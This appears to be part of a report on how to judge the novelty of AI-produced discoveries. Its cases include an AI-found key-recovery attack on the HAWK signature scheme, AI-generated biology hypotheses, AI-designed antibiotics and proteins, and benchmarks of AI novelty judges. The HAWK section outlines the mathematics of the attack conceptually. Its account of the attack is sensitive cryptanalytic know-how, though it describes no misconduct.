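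The distinction between new instances and new techniques affects how OpenAI applies its safety rules. A model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. New instances are enough for this. The other is to devise and carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI might count an untried sequence of known steps as a novel strategy, or it might require a new technique, which would be a much stricter requirement. AISI says its result supports the Critical rating for both models.

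### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented case concerns a mathematical flaw rather than a coding error. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and in May 2026 the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the third round of a public competition. No product used HAWK, so a CVE entry had no product flaw to record. CWE has a type for products that use a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, but it doesn't classify the ways of breaking one. An evaluator therefore has to compare the attack on HAWK with earlier papers, as they would for a result in mathematics.

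HAWK depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. It starts with a simple grid and disguises it. The secret key is a small table of numbers, B, that describes the disguise. The public key is

Q = B\*B,

where B\* is B with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Q gives the lengths and angles in the disguised grid but does not directly reveal B. An attacker has to find a table that fits Q, and the cost depends mostly on the number of dimensions in which the attacker must search for the shortest step between grid points.

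Several pieces of the attack were already public. In 2023, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, published a method that halves the dimension of the search for grids of this kind. For HAWK-*n*, whose grid has 2*n* dimensions, this left a search in *n* + 1 dimensions, which was no improvement on the best attack. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the grid could halve the size of the problem and so halve the bits of security. They knew of no usable symmetry and wrote that HAWK's security was unaffected. Pulles (2025), in *Hawk*, presented the result at NIST's own conference that September, so it was not obscure.

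Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. The entries of B are built from powers of a number ζ, as in *a* + *b*ζ + *c*ζ². According to Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, all the comparable earlier attacks they knew of used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ by 1/ζ. The new attack uses a different operation, τ, which replaces ζ by −ζ and so turns the example into *a* − *b*ζ + *c*ζ². Number theorists know τ well. The new step was to apply it to the key and form

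V = B⁻¹τ(B),

which measures how much τ changes B. Although V comes from the secret key, it is also one of the shortest steps in a second grid that anyone can compute from Q. This second grid has only *n* dimensions instead of 2*n*. An adapted version of Ducas's method finds V, and van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a working key.

A third paper, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), makes the new step easier to assess. It presents a different attack and appeared while participants in NIST's competition were still discussing Anthropic's. The table shows the largest search that each method needs.

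| Method | Dimension of the search | For HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Ducas's method alone | *n* + 1 | 513 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 3*n*/4 + 1 | 385 |
| Straznickas and Weis, with Mythos Preview | *n*/2 + 1 | 257 |

Mureau and Pellet-Mary's grid has 3*n*/2 dimensions. Straznickas and Weis get the same number if they replace τ with complex conjugation in their own construction, so most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the choice of τ.

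Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is roughly right for the size of the search. Straznickas and Weis can prove a smaller reduction in the number of operations for HAWK-512, from 2^150 to at most 2^108, though their less rigorous estimate of about 2^81 is close to half the original exponent. HAWK-512 is still impractical to attack. For HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers provided as a challenge, the attack recovers a key within a few hours on one server. Anyone can confirm that the attack works by checking that the recovered key signs messages.

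The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Mythos Preview read the literature and ran as several agents that exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. On DeepMind's autonomy scale this is probably close to an A, though Anthropic calls the work semi-autonomous.

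HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after the announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they did so because the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

### A new method or a new application?

The people who had come closest to the result thought the AI's step was small. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. He also pointed out that a human reached similar results later that week.

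Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, told a workshop in August that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well (Saarinen, 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*). *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an August essay published by the cipher designer Bruce Schneier, put Anthropic's cryptographic results among those that need no extensive new theory.

Cong Ling of Imperial College London was far more impressed. "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis," he wrote to colleagues on NIST's forum, in a message that Saarinen reproduces. Ling had tried to break HAWK himself. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, proposed a much more powerful attack. It would have been the more important result if it had worked, but it depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent about two days building the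 attack with AI tools. It worked in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version and in none of 51 when he doubled the size, and he traced the problem to the fourth assumption.

Ling's statement is compatible with van Gent and Ducas's, because Ling was judging who reached the result first and they were judging how large a step remained. Van Gent and Ducas know the earlier work best, but hindsight may have made the missing step look smaller to them. Nobody published that step in the year or so between van Gent and Pulles's paper and the AI's attack, although NIST was asking for more analysis of HAWK and the reward for breaking it was considerable.

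The human result two days later is better evidence that the idea was within reach. Knowing that an attack exists is a strong hint, as the Navier–Stokes dispute showed, so the announcement could have helped Mureau and Pellet-Mary. But in their summary they compare their result with Ducas's from 2023, not with Anthropic's stronger one, so much of their work was probably under way before the announcement. Ducas did not name the human he had in mind, so he may have meant someone else.

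On this evidence the attack is a transfer, because it applies a familiar symmetry to a problem where nobody had used it. Constructing the second grid is an original step within the attack. Straznickas and Weis expect the method to work in many other number systems, but it doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) cited the attack as a contrast to its own methods and did not reuse it. Repeated use against unrelated schemes would be a reason to raise the grade.

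Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for advice on crediting some of the attack's components to earlier work, and say that AI assistance makes such attribution harder. Without that advice, a reader might well have thought more of the attack was new.

Anthropic released a second result on the same day, and it shows that a new name is little evidence of a new concept. The result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster by removing a step that tried 256 possible values. It called its idea the Möbius Bridge. For now, the result is a new instance of a known type of attack, with a clever component that improves one stage. The attack is still far from practical. Two researchers needed nearly a month to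 become confident that the result was correct, because nobody can run the whole attack.

### Yearly lists as a benchmark

Most security benchmarks count successes. CryptanalysisBench, for example, contains 191 tasks, and The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes. Such scores don't show whether a model used a new method. Web security specialists come closer to judging novelty with their annual list of the ten best new web hacking techniques. They have compiled it since the mid-2000s, and the company PortSwigger now organises it. Researchers nominate work, a public vote produces a shortlist, and a panel of experts chooses the final ten.

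The lists are useful as an expert benchmark because they rank techniques rather than individual flaws, the panel's members know the earlier work, and each list has a date. Specialists could label each entry in the old lists as a new instance, a transfer or a new category. That would show how often human researchers produce a new category, which may not happen every year. If it happened only once in five years, a single year without one from an AI would mean very little.

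The lists would need changes before anyone used them to grade AI systems. They cover only the web, so the HAWK attack would not qualify. They always have ten entries, even in a weak year. A well-written article about a famous product has an advantage in the public vote. The panel can also see who did the work, so a technique could win or lose votes just because it came from an AI. A fairer version would hide the authors' names, accept AI and human entries from every branch of security, and let the panel leave places empty. Each panellist would have to name the closest earlier technique and say whether the existing defence against it still works.

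## Judging novelty in biology

Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 recovers a key within hours, and anyone can check that the key works. Claims in biology can rarely be checked so quickly. King points out that mathematicians establish a claim by proof, while an empirical science needs physical experiments. Experiments on cells, animals or patients can take months or years. Evaluators therefore have to judge separately whether anyone had proposed the idea before and whether an experiment supports it and adds to the earlier evidence.

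An idea and the evidence for it often differ in novelty. Swanson proposed his fish-oil hypothesis, a new idea, three years before a trial produced any evidence for it. A laboratory can also publish the first solid evidence for something specialists have suspected for decades. King's robot Adam could contribute both new ideas and new evidence, because it chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses and then ran them. Two of the best-known recent systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, leave the laboratory work to people.

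### Measuring similarity

To compare two molecules, chemists list the small structural features of each, such as a particular ring or a nitrogen atom bonded to a carbon. This list is the molecule's *fingerprint*. The *Tanimoto score* is the number of features the molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. If the molecules have *a* and *b* features and share *c*, then

T = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

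Suppose a new molecule has 10 features, a known antibiotic has 8, and they share 3. The score is 3/(10 + 8 − 3) = 0.2. Scores range from 0, for fingerprints with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. Researchers using AI to look for new antibiotics often discard any molecule that scores above about 0.4 or 0.5 against a known antibiotic.

These cut-offs are conventions, and the score depends on which features the software lists. If the software also recorded five very common features that both molecules share, the same pair would score 8/(15 + 13 − 8) = 0.4. A Tanimoto score therefore means little unless the researchers say which kind of fingerprint they used.

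Structural similarity is also a poor guide to what a molecule does. Fentanyl looks little like morphine but activates the same receptor. Testosterone and estradiol look much alike but act mainly on different receptors. In a 2002 study at Abbott Laboratories, a molecule with a similarity score of at least 0.85 to an active molecule had only about a 30% chance of being active itself.

For proteins, the simplest measure is *sequence identity*, the percentage of positions where two chains have the same amino acid after software lines them up. Long chains with more than about 35% identity almost always fold into similar shapes. Below that, sequence alone becomes an unreliable guide to shape. Human myoglobin and the alpha chain of haemoglobin match at only about a quarter of their positions, yet they have the same fold.

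Researchers compare folds with the *TM-score*. Software lays one structure over the other and measures the distance *d*ᵢ between each matched pair of amino acids. For a protein of length *L*,

TM = (1/*L*) × Σ 1 / (1 + (*d*ᵢ/*d*₀)²),

where *d*₀ is a reference distance that depends on *L*. A perfectly matched pair adds 1 to the sum, and a pair *d*₀ apart adds ½. Two proteins that score above 0.5 usually have the same fold. The search for a match should include predicted structures as well as those solved by experiment. King notes that the AlphaFold database has predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so a fold that looks new may already be there.

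A drug's *mechanism of action* is the way it produces its effect. To find an antibiotic's mechanism, researchers can grow bacteria in low doses of the drug until resistant mutants appear and then sequence the mutants' DNA. If the mutations cluster in one gene, the protein it encodes is probably the target. Researchers also try the drug on bacteria that resist existing antibiotics, because a drug that works differently should still kill many of them.

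| What may be new | Test | Rough threshold for "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecule | Tanimoto score against known drugs | Below 0.4 or 0.5 |
| Protein sequence | Identity with the nearest known protein | No fixed line; below 30% is distant |
| Protein fold | TM-score against known and predicted structures | Below 0.5 |
| Phage species | Identity across the whole genome | Below 95% |
| Mechanism of action | Resistant mutants, biochemical tests | None |

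### The phage-tail hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns the unpublished finding about phages mentioned earlier. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* compares a phage to a microscopic syringe. The phage's head holds DNA, and its tail latches onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. Many phages can infect only one species. Phages have their own parasites, called satellites, which are pieces of DNA that use a phage's machinery to spread.

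José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial study a family of satellites called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which make their own heads but have no tails. Their team wanted to explain how the same cf-PICIs had got into different species of bacteria, and had found that the heads can attach to tails from phages that infect different species. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a different tail gives the satellite a new host. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) reports the experiments and was published the year after the AI test.

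In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the research question and the introduction and references from the team's paper. The team had withheld the results because of a pending patent. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the system as a group of cooperating agents. Some propose hypotheses, while others criticise them, combine them and rank them through a tournament of simulated debates. Within two days the system returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's finding. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Penadés emailed Google to check whether it had seen his work, and that it had not.

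Much of the answer had already been published. In 2017 *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* reported two islands from different species of *Staphylococcus* that differed at only 3 of 13,847 positions. It argued that such islands probably cross between species constantly by using machinery that many phages share. Two years later *Hijacking the Hijackers* described islands that travel in particles built from phage proteins and move between genera. Both papers concern ordinary islands, which use the phage's head as well as its tail.

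The closest earlier work was the team's own 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take only tails from phages. Critics pointed out that Co-Scientist had been given this paper. When the team wrote it, they thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICI heads can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it did not share the assumption that had held the team back.

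Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. He accepted the critics' facts but defended the value of the combination. The system's working notes could show which account is right. It would be impressive if an agent had raised the same-cell limit and given a reason to doubt it. If no agent mentioned the limit, the critics' explanation would seem more plausible.

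Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, chose their question because its answer had taken years to find and was still unpublished. This was a good way to rule out copying, but the test was lenient. The question was based on the fact that cf-PICIs cross between species, which people had to notice first. The judges were not independent, because Penadés and Costa worked with Google on the project. If Co-Scientist had ranked its five explanations at random, the right one would still have had a one in five chance of coming first. One question also can't show how often the system is right.

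The Live Science headline *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compares two different jobs. The researchers spent years finding and testing the idea, whereas the AI only proposed it. Without the team's experiments, nobody could have known that the first of the AI's five explanations was correct. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she considered the study more of a showcase.

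Nature published the main Co-Scientist paper on 19 May 2026. The journal's press release credits the system with having "uncovered key genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance". For the phage tails, "proposed" would be accurate instead of "uncovered", since people had uncovered the mechanism first. The release also describes new drug targets for liver fibrosis and drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. The leukaemia candidates worked in cell lines and still need preclinical and clinical assessment. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotech company Alcyomics, objected in 2025 that the drugs the system suggested for liver fibrosis were already well known to reduce scarring.

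The idea about phage tails was a new instance of a known kind of piracy and had a very close precedent. The team's result was not public, so it wasn't prior art for Co-Scientist's proposal, but the team found the answer first and supplied all the evidence. The case is therefore better evidence of what the system can do than of a contribution to biology.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, by contrast, made its proposal before anyone had done the experiment. The proposal concerned age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of blindness in older people. In the wet form, abnormal blood vessels grow and leak under the retina. The dry form is more common and involves a slower loss of cells.

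A layer called the retinal pigment epithelium keeps the eye's light-sensitive cells healthy by swallowing the worn-out tips they shed each day, a process called *phagocytosis*. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that Robin drew ten possible disease mechanisms from the literature and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top proposal was to treat dry AMD by increasing phagocytosis.

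In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report that Robin then chose candidate drugs, ten of which people tested on cells. The best was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin next proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on, and found increased activity in one that helps cells export fats. In a second round of tests, the best drug was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. FutureHouse announced ripasudil as a novel candidate for dry AMD.

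Researchers had been working on ROCK inhibitors for the retina for years. Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues (2017), in *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*, named AMD as one of the diseases the drugs might treat and noted that ripasudil eye drops reach the retina in rabbits. Their evidence was mostly about inflammation, blood vessels and scarring, and the last two belong to wet AMD. *ROCK Inhibitor-Induced Promotion of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cell Motility during Wound Healing* suggested Y-27632 for AMD patients with tears in the pigment layer. *An update on long-acting therapies in chronic sight-threatening eye diseases* reported that by 2022 a company was testing an implant that released a ROCK inhibitor in people with wet AMD.

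The precedent for phagocytosis is even closer. Mao and Finnemann (2021), in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*, studied pigment cells from rats that lacked MerTK, a receptor the cells need to swallow fragments. A cell has to form a cup under each fragment before taking it in. With Y-27632, the share of fragments with a cup rose from 9% to 80%, and the cells took in 2.6 times as many fragments. They suggested ROCK inhibitor eye drops, but for the inherited blindness that a faulty MerTK gene causes.

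Six months before Robin's announcement, Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor* that they had given a related drug to human pigment cells. They measured autophagy, the process by which cells break down waste, including fragments they have swallowed. The compartments where this happens increased by 56%, and the researchers named ROCK as a potential target in AMD.

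The table splits Robin's claim into its elements and shows which of them each earlier paper contains:

| Source | Ripasudil | More phagocytosis | AMD | Dry form singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mao and Finnemann | No, Y-27632 | Yes | No | No |
| Catral and colleagues | No, Y-39983 | No, autophagy | Yes | No |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

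None of the three earlier papers contains the whole claim, so Robin's idea passes the first step of the patent test against them. The second step is much harder, because a specialist who had read all three could easily have combined them. FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD. The word "dry" matters a great deal, because Catral and colleagues wrote about AMD in general. But their argument rests on the build-up of waste under the retina, which is typical of the dry form.

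The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Andrew White of FutureHouse welcomed comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they meant people believed it. FutureHouse conceded that this was not a "move 37", the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. The idea is best classified as a transfer over a short distance.

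The experiment deserves a little more credit. When Mao and Finnemann gave Y-27632 to normal rat cells whose MerTK receptors were active, cup formation did not change, so nobody could have assumed that a ROCK inhibitor would increase phagocytosis in cells without the defect. FutureHouse has since reported supporting results from primary human cells. But increased phagocytosis in cultured cells does not show that a treatment would preserve a patient's sight. According to Nature's press release, the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

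The 2026 Nature paper on Robin contains a more original proposal. Robin suggested using KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the body clock, to increase phagocytosis by altering the pigment cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. Biologists already knew that phagocytosis peaks soon after the lights come on, so this is also a transfer, but there is less closely related earlier work than there is for ripasudil.

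*RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, a separate 2026 study, investigates scarring in AMD. It could easily be mistaken for a replication of Robin's result because it also treated human pigment cells with ripasudil. Evidence that ripasudil reduces scarring would support the drug as a treatment, but it would not support Robin's idea about phagocytosis. A replication would have to measure phagocytosis again, in a laboratory with no connection to FutureHouse.

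### Antibiotics found with AI

Novelty claims about antibiotics are easier to assess because chemists can judge the molecule, its structural class, its target and its mechanism separately. Halicin, which a team led from MIT announced in 2020, is a case where these distinctions matter. The team tested about 2,300 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, trained a neural network on the results, and used it to score about 6,000 drugs and former drug candidates. Halicin, which stood out among these, killed many resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

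Chemists had already studied the molecule as a possible diabetes drug, so it was not new, but its structure was unusual for an antibiotic. Its Tanimoto similarity to metronidazole, the most similar antibiotic the team found, was only about 0.21. Its similarity to a set of antiparasitic drugs with the same kind of nitro group was about 0.37, so it was less isolated than a comparison with antibiotics alone would suggest.

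Researchers usually look for an antibiotic's target by examining resistant mutants, but *E. coli* did not become resistant to halicin in 30 days, so the team had none to examine. Other experiments indicated that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use for energy. Scientists already knew of compounds that do this, so the contribution was a new use for a known molecule. Other laboratories have since confirmed that halicin kills bacteria, including *Staphylococcus aureus* growing in protective films, but it has not become a treatment for people.

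In December 2023 some of the same researchers reported what they called a structural class of antibiotics. They had tested about 39,000 compounds and used the results to train models, which they then used to search 12 million more. The models also indicated which part of each molecule accounted for the prediction, and the researchers grouped the hits by these parts. Two compounds with the same core killed MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *S. aureus*, and one worked in mice.

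In 2025 the group had generative models design molecules that did not already exist. Chemists made 24 of the designs, and seven killed bacteria selectively. The best two were NG1, which kills the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, and DN1, which kills MRSA.

| Compound | Molecule | Structural class, among antibiotics | Target or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin, 2020 | Known | New | Known: disrupts the gradient across the membrane |
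| MRSA compounds, 2023 | Already in chemical catalogues | New | Apparently the same as halicin's |
| NG1, 2025 | New | New | LptA, a protein that helps build the outer membrane |
| DN1, 2025 | New | New | Broad damage to the membrane, as with older drugs |

NG1 has the best claim to a new target, because no approved antibiotic acts on LptA. But researchers had already reported in 2018 that thanatin, a natural defence molecule from an insect, binds to the same protein.

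The 2023 compounds raise a question about the scale, because chemists had to add a new structural class for them, but a structural class records only what a molecule looks like. Bacteria that can withstand the loss of their membrane gradient might survive both halicin and the new class, despite the difference in structure. An evaluator should say "a new category of structure with a known mechanism", because many readers will take "new class" alone to mean that the drug works in a new way.

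### Designed proteins and genomes

Generative models can also design proteins. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced esmGFP, a glowing protein created with its model ESM3. The nearest known fluorescent protein matched it at only 58% of positions. Its designers estimated that natural evolution would need 500 million years to produce that much difference. The sequence was certainly new, but the protein is a new, though distant, instance of a known kind, because it has the same barrel-shaped fold as its natural relatives and glows by the same chemistry.

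A new fold would be a larger step, but people have already designed one with earlier software. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory described Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. A protein with a new fold can also do what natural proteins already do. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported AI-designed enzymes that cut certain chemical bonds. Their folds were new to that family of enzymes, but they used a known mechanism, carrying out the reaction with the same small set of amino acids as the natural enzymes.

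CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes rather than single proteins. They made nearly 300 of the genomes chemically and obtained 16 working phages. A mixture of these phages stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural phage on which the designs were based, but a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

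That natural phage, ΦX174, has only 11 genes, and another team had already built its genome from chemicals in 2003. One of the AI's versions was about 93% identical to its closest natural relative. A taxonomist could call it a new species because it falls below the usual 95% threshold, but that threshold measures accumulated changes in DNA. The phage still infects *E. coli* in the same general way, with versions of the same genes, so biologically it is a new instance of a known kind of phage.

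The design method has a stronger claim to novelty than any of the phages. In the 11,259 documents on AI and genomes that CAS analysed, most of the work predicts things about existing genomes or applies them in medicine. The people who built and trained Evo deserve credit for the method. Its next test will be whether it works on organisms much more complicated than ΦX174.

### Why a new category takes longest

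A biologist can use a database search to show that a molecule is new and an overnight test to show that it kills bacteria. Showing that it works by a new mechanism takes much longer because researchers have to rule out the known mechanisms, often with a separate experiment for each. Doctors have prescribed the antibiotic daptomycin since 2003, but in 2020 researchers were still arguing about exactly how it kills bacteria.

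AI can shorten part of this work. In 2025 researchers at McMaster University and MIT used a model to predict where a new compound, enterololin, was likely to bind. Its prediction, which came quickly, was LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria use to send lipoproteins (proteins with fats attached) to their outer membrane. The team then spent months growing resistant bacteria, finding mutations in the genes for those proteins and running further tests. Google DeepMind calls validation the new bottleneck in the title of its essay on AI agents. Validation is slowest for new categories, because a model trained on known mechanisms can help check those but has fewer examples to guide it towards an unknown one.

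Other laboratories also have to replicate the finding, preferably in other organisms. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that the disease scrapie comes from an infectious protein, which he called a prion. Every infectious agent that biologists understood carried genes, so prions, if real, were clearly a new category. Prusiner won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1997, but some scientists remained doubtful. It took until 2010 for a team to make highly infectious prions from protein grown in bacteria, with some added fat and RNA.

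In 2010 another group announced a bacterium that could apparently build its DNA with arsenic in place of phosphorus, which would also have been a new category. Two teams reported in 2012 that they could not confirm it, and the journal Science retracted the paper in 2025. In the first year after each announcement, an evaluator would have had one laboratory's surprising data and a claim that contradicted the textbooks, and only later experiments supported the prion claim but not the arsenic one.

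## How reliable experts, AI judges and citation scores are

Experts disagreed about prions for decades, but evaluators in every field still depend on expert opinion to decide what is new. AI systems now produce more results than experts can read. Two alternatives are an AI judge, which is a language model asked to rate a piece of work or decide whether to accept it, and a score calculated from a paper's citations or wording. Researchers have tested experts, AI judges and these scores, mostly on machine-learning papers, because ICLR, a large conference in that field, publishes its reviews.

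### Experts

The University of Sussex and RAND Europe collected more than 41,000 experts' opinions on the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from every discipline. Thirty teams then built indicators to predict the ratings without seeing them. The organisers did not define novelty in advance, according to Anajama (2026) in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot…*. A high rating could therefore reflect a new theory, method, dataset or discovery, or a new combination of old ideas.

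The winner was LENS, from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. LENS uses a language model to read a paper and some of the works it cites, reconstruct what the field knew at the time, and weigh arguments for and against the paper's novelty (Demes, 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*). It produces a score from 0 to 100, a range of uncertainty and a written justification that a reader can check.

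LENS came closest to the experts' ratings, but Anajama gives no figure for how close it came or for how well the experts agreed with each other. Sarah Otner, who led the project, said the aim was to model "what (statistically) noisy, disagreeable humans do". RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* describes the entrants' target as accuracy against the experts' scores. An indicator that wins by matching those scores will also reproduce any mistake that most experts make.

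Two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford suggest that experts can overrate the novelty of an AI's ideas when they judge them before anyone has carried them out. In the first, in 2024, more than 100 language-processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from an AI. The reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. In the second study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers rated the resulting papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's lead disappeared.

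Carrying out an idea does not change what other people had already published, so the reviewers who saw only the ideas were probably rating something besides novelty, such as how exciting the plan sounded. A short plan also lets a reader imagine a more original project than the one that gets built. The study covered few projects, all from one field, and its AI ideas came from 2024 models, so the size of the drop in scores may not apply to current systems.

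Reviewers' novelty scores are also hard to separate from their view of a paper's quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) uses 200 ICLR papers that reviewers agreed had either very high or very low technical novelty. In 93.5% of cases, the conference had accepted the paper if its novelty was rated high and rejected it if its novelty was rated low. That alone could just mean that the conference values novelty.

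An AI judge called RAG-Novelty, which reads a paper along with a summary of related work, gave novelty scores that correlated strongly with the reviewers' (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one for a random other paper, the correlation fell only to 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The judge had therefore matched the reviewers' scores without comparing the papers to related work, most likely by recognising good papers.

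Annotators can disagree on narrower questions too. For *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, annotators used a five-point scale to rate how fully an earlier claim covered a later one. Two annotators chose the same level for only 41% of the pairs and came within one level of each other for 74%.

### AI judges

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI judges reach the same verdicts as reviewers. Its 1,381 ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point. A model reads each idea and an average of 25 related abstracts, then rates the idea's novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel") and explains its rating.

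GPT-5, the best of seven models, gave good reasons for its verdicts. It made about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and it rarely invented anything. But the verdicts themselves were poor. Schopf and Färber measured them with an F1 score, which is high only if a model is usually right when it picks a level of novelty and also finds most of the ideas at that level. GPT-5 averaged 17.2 out of 100 across the five levels. No model correctly identified any idea as "not novel".

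GPT-5's answers were off by 0.93 points on average. A judge that chose level 3 every time would have done better, with an average error of 0.86 points, because most of the ideas are near the middle of the scale.

Newer models did no better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best scored 17.1. The models mostly chose levels 3 and 4, even when their own reasoning supported a different level. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the level from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. With a small open model, this raised the score to 25.2. The classifier also beat models that the team had fine-tuned on the same ratings, so some useful information seems to get lost between the reasoning and the verdict.

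*NovBench* (2026) grades models' written assessments of a paper's novelty on four dimensions. According to Arleo's summary in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, it found that models are better at expressing novelty than at understanding it. RINoBench's results are similar. An editor can use an AI judge's list of similarities and differences as a starting point, but a sensible list doesn't mean the judge's verdict is reliable.

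The verdict can also depend on a single sentence in the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired highly rated ICLR papers, which reviewers had praised for originality, with ideas from an older Claude model. The model was given only the research area and wrote each idea in one attempt. A computer science professor who did not know the sources compared 30 of the pairs and found the human idea more novel every time. The strongest AI judge had got most of those 30 wrong.

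One prompt for the judges included a statement that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Deleting that statement changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and reduced its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The changed verdicts are a concern even if the labels are unreliable, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

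Some AI judges did well under the right conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of 92.5 when it assessed ideas one at a time with no definition of novelty in the prompt. But the test used only ideas at the extremes of novelty, and a prompt that helped one model often hurt another. When Sternlicht and colleagues used judges to compare the ideas of two AI systems, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. A company could therefore find that its system's ideas are more novel than a rival's simply because of how it worded the prompt.

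Giving the judges related abstracts helped surprisingly little. In one case, a judge first agreed with reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts. The papers showed that each concept already existed, but not that anyone had combined them. Patent examiners treat these as separate questions, and an AI judge's prompt should too. Even with unlimited web search, a newer model did worse than Opus 4.6 with five abstracts.

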